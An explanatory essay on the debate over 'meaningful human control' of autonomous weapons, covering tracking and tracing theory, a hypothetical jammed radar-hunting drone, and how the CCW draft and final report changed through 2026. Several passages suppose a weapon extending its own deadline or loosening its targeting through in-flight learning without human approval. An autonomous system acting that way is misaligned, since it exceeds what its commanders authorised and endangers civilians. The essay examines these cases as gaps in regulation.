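In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires legal reviews of new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use by calling for such control over individual attacks. The group considered it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, or for a person to press a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, with no idea what is happening at the target. The second arrangement involves a human, so the word "meaningful" was needed to rule it out.

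The group did not specify how much human control it wanted beyond pressing a button. This helped the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, because governments could endorse it while disagreeing about what it required.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In Fischer and Ravizza's example, a learner steers a dual-control car to the right. The instructor also wants to go right and would take over if the learner tried anything else. The learner could not have made the car go left, but still steered it and is responsible for the turn because it came from the learner's own response to reasons. This kind of control does not require the power to change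 the outcome, so a commander might have it over a weapon that nobody can communicate with.

### Two conditions and a jammed drone

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond, demonstrably, to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. For a weapon, these include reasons against an attack, such as civilians nearby, as well as the commander's aims. A system meets this condition if it would behave differently when those reasons were different, however many layers of software separate a person from the strike. A weapon can fail even with a pilot steering it, for example if a delayed picture hides a crowd.

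Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may justly hold them responsible. The condition is meant to prevent cases in which a machine does harm and everyone involved can truthfully say they did not know enough to stop it. The Patriot shootings of 2003 came close to this, because tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft but the crews had not been warned of this in training.

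If jamming cuts the link to the drone that is hunting radar trucks, tracing is still satisfied as long as the commander knew how the drone behaves without a link and accepted responsibility for the mission.

It is less clear whether the drone meets the tracking condition. It responds to some reasons, since it will hold fire if a truck leaves the rectangle, but it would attack at 14:18 whether or not the refugees were there. Software that recognised a crowd would make the drone responsive to their presence, though not to a ceasefire. A commander can therefore be fully answerable for a weapon that does not respond to the reason that now matters most.

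The result also depends on what counts as the system, which for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven includes the people and institutions around a device. If the commander chose an empty stretch of desert because no civilians could reach it within 40 minutes, the mission as a whole responded to the risk to civilians at the planning stage. It responded much less if the area contained a main road.

### Are limits set beforehand enough?

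The case for prior limits starts from the law, which judges attackers on the information reasonably available when they decide. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell, yet few people would say the crew lacks control of it. On this view, a commander who sets the targets, area and time makes the same kind of judgement about a wider range of outcomes.

Several delegations argued along these lines in the last week of the Geneva talks, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel held that people can exercise judgement without supervising a weapon continuously, through its design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Canada said that people could take the necessary steps before or during an attack. Singapore gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds,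 when a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully.

The ICRC, which wants a treaty, accepted part of this argument. It told the meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that events that would make the commander call off the attack occur at random in the rectangle, on average once every 20 hours. The chance of at least one during a 40-minute mission is about 3.3% (1 − e^(−40/1,200)). Halving both the time and the area would cut it to about 0.8%. Limits on time and area make a permission less likely to become outdated, but they do not help the people in danger once it has.

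Critics can reply that the comparison with artillery is misleading. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, near a point that a person chose, whereas the drone may search for 40 minutes and picks the object itself. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the legal duty to verify a target attaches to the specific person or object under attack. On this reading, a commander who approves attacks on "radar vehicles" has not yet verified any vehicle. Similarly, mobile rocket launchers may be lawful targets as a class, but that does not establish that a detected object is a launcher rather than a civilian van.

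Defenders of prior limits can answer that the law requires attackers to do only what is feasible to verify a target, and that a commander can do much of this by choosing the area well. If reconnaissance has found four radar trucks in the rectangle and no other vehicles, a match is very probably a radar truck. This argument is much weaker if the rectangle also contains 200 other vehicles.

Norway objected to wording that it read as requiring only a judgement before activation. It said such a judgement would sometimes be enough, but that the duty to take constant care of civilians requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Building on an Irish proposal, Norway wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgements while the weapon operates. Pakistan agreed, warning that a state could otherwise satisfy the text with an honest forecast that the attack would be lawful, even if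 it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

Singapore thought that the Irish wording implied constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway disagreed. It said that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then, but they need not control it the rest of the time.

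This reply works better for air defence than for jamming. Circumstances are unlikely to change enough in a few seconds to call for a new judgement, but they may well do so over 40 minutes, and a commander whose link is jammed cannot act on the change. A strict reading of Norway's wording would rule out many missions under jamming unless the weapon stopped when it lost contact, while a loose reading would require only that the weapon obey any stop order that reached it.

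Limits set in advance are most convincing when little can change before the permission ends, or when the weapon can detect the changes that matter. An attack on a warship's radar far from shipping lanes might qualify. A mission against trucks beside a road that refugees may use probably would not, even if the commander had chosen the limits carefully.

### The December 2025 draft

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also contains the protocol on mines. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This allowed the experts to draft the contents of a treaty without agreeing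 that there should be one.

Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). It listed measures that states "should" take to ensure this, but used the stronger word "must" for some other duties.

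One measure was to make sure that the people responsible could anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon could undertake by itself. The draft gave no figures for these limits.

The limit on engagements can stop a repeated error before a deadline would. If a ground vehicle carries several missiles and its software begins to mistake buses for radar trucks, a time limit would let it repeat the mistake until 14:40, but a limit of two engagements would stop it after the second. Norway described such a cap as the point at which the weapon needs a new authorisation. Like a timer, a counter on the weapon works without a communications link. The limit makes less difference for a drone that destroys itself in its only attack, unless it covers a whole swarm.

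Another measure was to ensure that the weapon could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This would stop the radar drone from extending its own deadline to 15:00 if it could not reach the commander, but presumably not from changing course inside the rectangle. The word "significantly" left harder cases unclear, such as software that kept learning in flight and might gradually accept more kinds of vehicle as radar trucks even though the written target type stayed the same.

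The draft also recommended confining weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Other provisions covered training, understandable controls and automation bias, all areas in which Patriot had had problems.

### What "and/or" allows when the link fails

The measure on stopping a weapon recommended that states ensure LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A weapon could meet this recommendation if people could switch it off, if it had a mechanism that ended the danger automatically, or both. The choice matters most if the commander wants to stop the radar drone at 14:15.

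| What the designers fit | Link working at 14:15 | Link jammed at 14:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivation by radio only | The commander can stop the drone | The stop order does not arrive, and the drone has no automatic stop mechanism |
| Self-deactivation at 14:40 only | The commander cannot stop the drone | The drone stops at 14:40 |
| Both | The commander can stop the drone | The drone stops at 14:40 |

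If the drone could be deactivated only by radio, it could meet this recommendation and still have no working way to stop during the jamming. The separate limit on duration might end its permission at 14:40, but this too was only something states "should" impose. The commander could not save the refugees if the drone had only a timer, even with a perfect link.

Replacing "and/or" with "and" would have required both mechanisms, but it would not have closed the gap between 14:15 and 14:40. Closing it would require the drone to deactivate itself after a set time without contact, as under a lease. The draft allowed this design but did not require it. It set no deadline for self-destruction and no acceptable failure rate, whereas the mine protocol specifies both for scattered anti-personnel mines. The draft also left "timely" undefined, although a stop that takes two seconds may be too late for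 a fast automatic gun.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the choice open. Some weapons, such as simple mines, have no receiver for a stop order, and adding one gives an enemy a channel to attack. Self-destruction could be the more dangerous option for a large drone above a town. These arguments support different rules for different weapons more than they support a rule that lets designers choose radio deactivation alone for a drone they expect an enemy to jam.

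### What the experts adopted on 4 September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 compared the report with the chair's June draft and found that many safeguards were missing. Most of these safeguards had also been in the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
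| Definition | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | A combination "operating together" |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Use prohibited | Deleted |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States to refrain, with an exception for training and countermeasures | Deleted |
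| Number of autonomous engagements | One of the limits on the scale of an operation | Deleted |
| Significant changes to mission parameters without a human | States to prevent them | Deleted |
| Changes to a weapon that affect its targeting | States to review them | Deleted |

The June draft had also included a provision for states to ensure that a weapon's operation was adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel objected that some of these terms were unclear. Türkiye called absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for predictability to be absolute. None of the four terms appears in the final report, according to 한겨레21.

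A week later, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, France gave its own list of gaps, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It named reviews of modified weapons, limits on changes to mission parameters, the technical details of testing and the practical side of accountability. Panama added ethical considerations and some guidance on applying human judgement and control. Neither mentioned deactivation or self-destruction, which suggests that some version of that measure survived, but not whether it kept the wording "and/or".

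The dispute over unpredictable effects shows how the deletions came about. Israel argued that the law requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess expected harm using the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects in order to use it lawfully. The United States considered the prohibition redundant because another paragraph already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Austria answered that the clause reflected existing law and had long been in the text without objection. Israel objected to the clause's substance, so the governments evidently disagreed about what existing law requires. If the clause did repeat existing law, removing it changed no one's obligations.

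For a weapon out of contact, the most important deletion may be the clause on mission parameters, because a limit set beforehand protects people only if the weapon cannot relax it. Israel had wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate humanitarian law, arguing that a system might lawfully update itself within constraints people had already defined. That is a fair point if the commander has approved, say, a 20-minute extension under stated conditions, because the drone would still be acting within its permission. It does not justify an extension that nobody approved. The agreed elements no longer specifically address such an extension, though the deletion does not make it lawful.

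The new definition is broader in some respects. It covers any combination "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with fatal results without an operator intervening. Before the group adopted it, the chair stated for the record that what matters is a system's capability, not its intended purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone with an unused hunting mode would therefore be covered, although the American directive might treat it as semi-autonomous. The chair also distinguished a class of targets, such as radar vehicles, from a particular formation that the attack's planners had identified. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a class is still covered.

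The legal scholar Aurel Sari warns in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the phrase "operating together" may cover more than the governments intended. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another system may confirm it and a third may attack, and these roles can change during the operation. Sensors that are not weapons might then count as parts of a weapon and need legal review. It may also be impossible to determine in advance which combination of systems will make up the autonomous weapon, so a commander would find it harder to know exactly what they are authorising.

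### Judgement before control, or after it

Much of the argument in the last week was about the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain also supported it, arguing that armed forces control weapons through many rules and technical measures, and that control by an individual is only one of them.

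Pakistan and Norway preferred the older order, which put judgement before control. Pakistan argued that people first judge what the law requires and then use control to put that judgement into effect. It also feared that "control" without the word "human" could include a machine controlling itself. The final text partly addresses this concern. France said the text reaffirms that humans exercise control over autonomous systems, and Italy said they may do so directly or indirectly.

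Neither order settles what a jammed drone should do. Norway said that even its preferred phrase did not require constant direct control, so both versions allow a commander to rely on limits set before launch. The deleted measures would have mattered more in practice, because they partly specified those limits.

### Support for human control, disagreement about law

Almost every government in the talks favours human control in some form, but they disagree about who should decide what it requires and whether those requirements should bind them.

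The United States had earlier objected to treating "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as a legal standard. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it called the phrase new, said humanitarian law did not require it, and pointed out that states interpreted such terms differently. After the September agreement, it praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement and proposed several more years of expert work, with voluntary exchanges on national practice.

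Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important part of complying with humanitarian law, but that each state should choose how to exercise it. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could bring humanitarian benefits. Under this approach, each government would decide what its weapons do when communications fail.

China puts more weight on being able to stop a weapon. Its 2018 working paper listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody could terminate the weapon once it had started. A 2022 Chinese paper used the same five to describe unacceptable systems, and said that people should be able to suspend acceptable ones at any time. The radar drone fits neither description well, because its commander can stop it when the link works but not when the link is jammed. In September 2026 China supported developing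 rules further under the CCW, with a mandate that all the parties could accept.

Türkiye joined the consensus with conditions. It said that the elements created no new legal obligations, that the references to control and human judgement did not require constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty which contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, and did not want the text to imply that those rules bound it.

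Britain called the agreed report a significant milestone. It wanted a new mandate that could win broad support, and did not say in the preparatory meeting whether the result should be binding.

On the other side, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, had said in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 countries supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, but still wanted negotiations to start from what remained. Switzerland favoured a binding instrument under the CCW and was open to combining it with political commitments.

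Before the final session, the ICRC asked governments to keep the draft intact. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) named four parts as essential: the definition, the prohibitions, the measures for human judgement and control, and the requirements on testing and predictability. Governments then removed provisions from the last three. The ICRC also wanted two rules that the draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. The radar mission would satisfy both rules, but the refugees would still be in danger.

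Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final report did not reflect all the progress governments had made, but was a sufficient basis for a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots ties its demand for a binding instrument to accountability. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. This is disputable under tracing, because a commander who knowingly launches a weapon that cannot be recalled may be fully responsible for what it does. The coalition's argument is stronger for a commander who could not have understood how the weapon would behave.

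### A mandate without a decision on legal force

The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Several proposals for a new mandate were ready before the conference met. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

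The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, had prevented such a mandate. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law was enough. The parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

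The Swiss government and the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". That description is defensible, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots considered the outcome diluted. Leaving the legal force open may keep reluctant governments in the talks. But because the text could later become binding, those governments have a reason to resist precise wording, while governments that want a treaty have a reason to insist on it.

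Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United Nations General Assembly votes by majority, and 163 countries in its disarmament committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026, according to Løvold. Such a resolution does not oblige states to limit their weapons, and a country could vote for it without supporting a treaty.

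The General Assembly could nevertheless start treaty negotiations in which no state had a veto, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the issue out of the CCW, and South Korea wanted to keep all the major states in one process. A treaty made elsewhere might not bind the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons, but the Ottawa Convention on landmines gives some reason to think it could still influence them. Governments negotiated that convention outside the CCW and the United States never joined, yet the country followed similar restrictions in most of the world until it began to drop them in December 2025.
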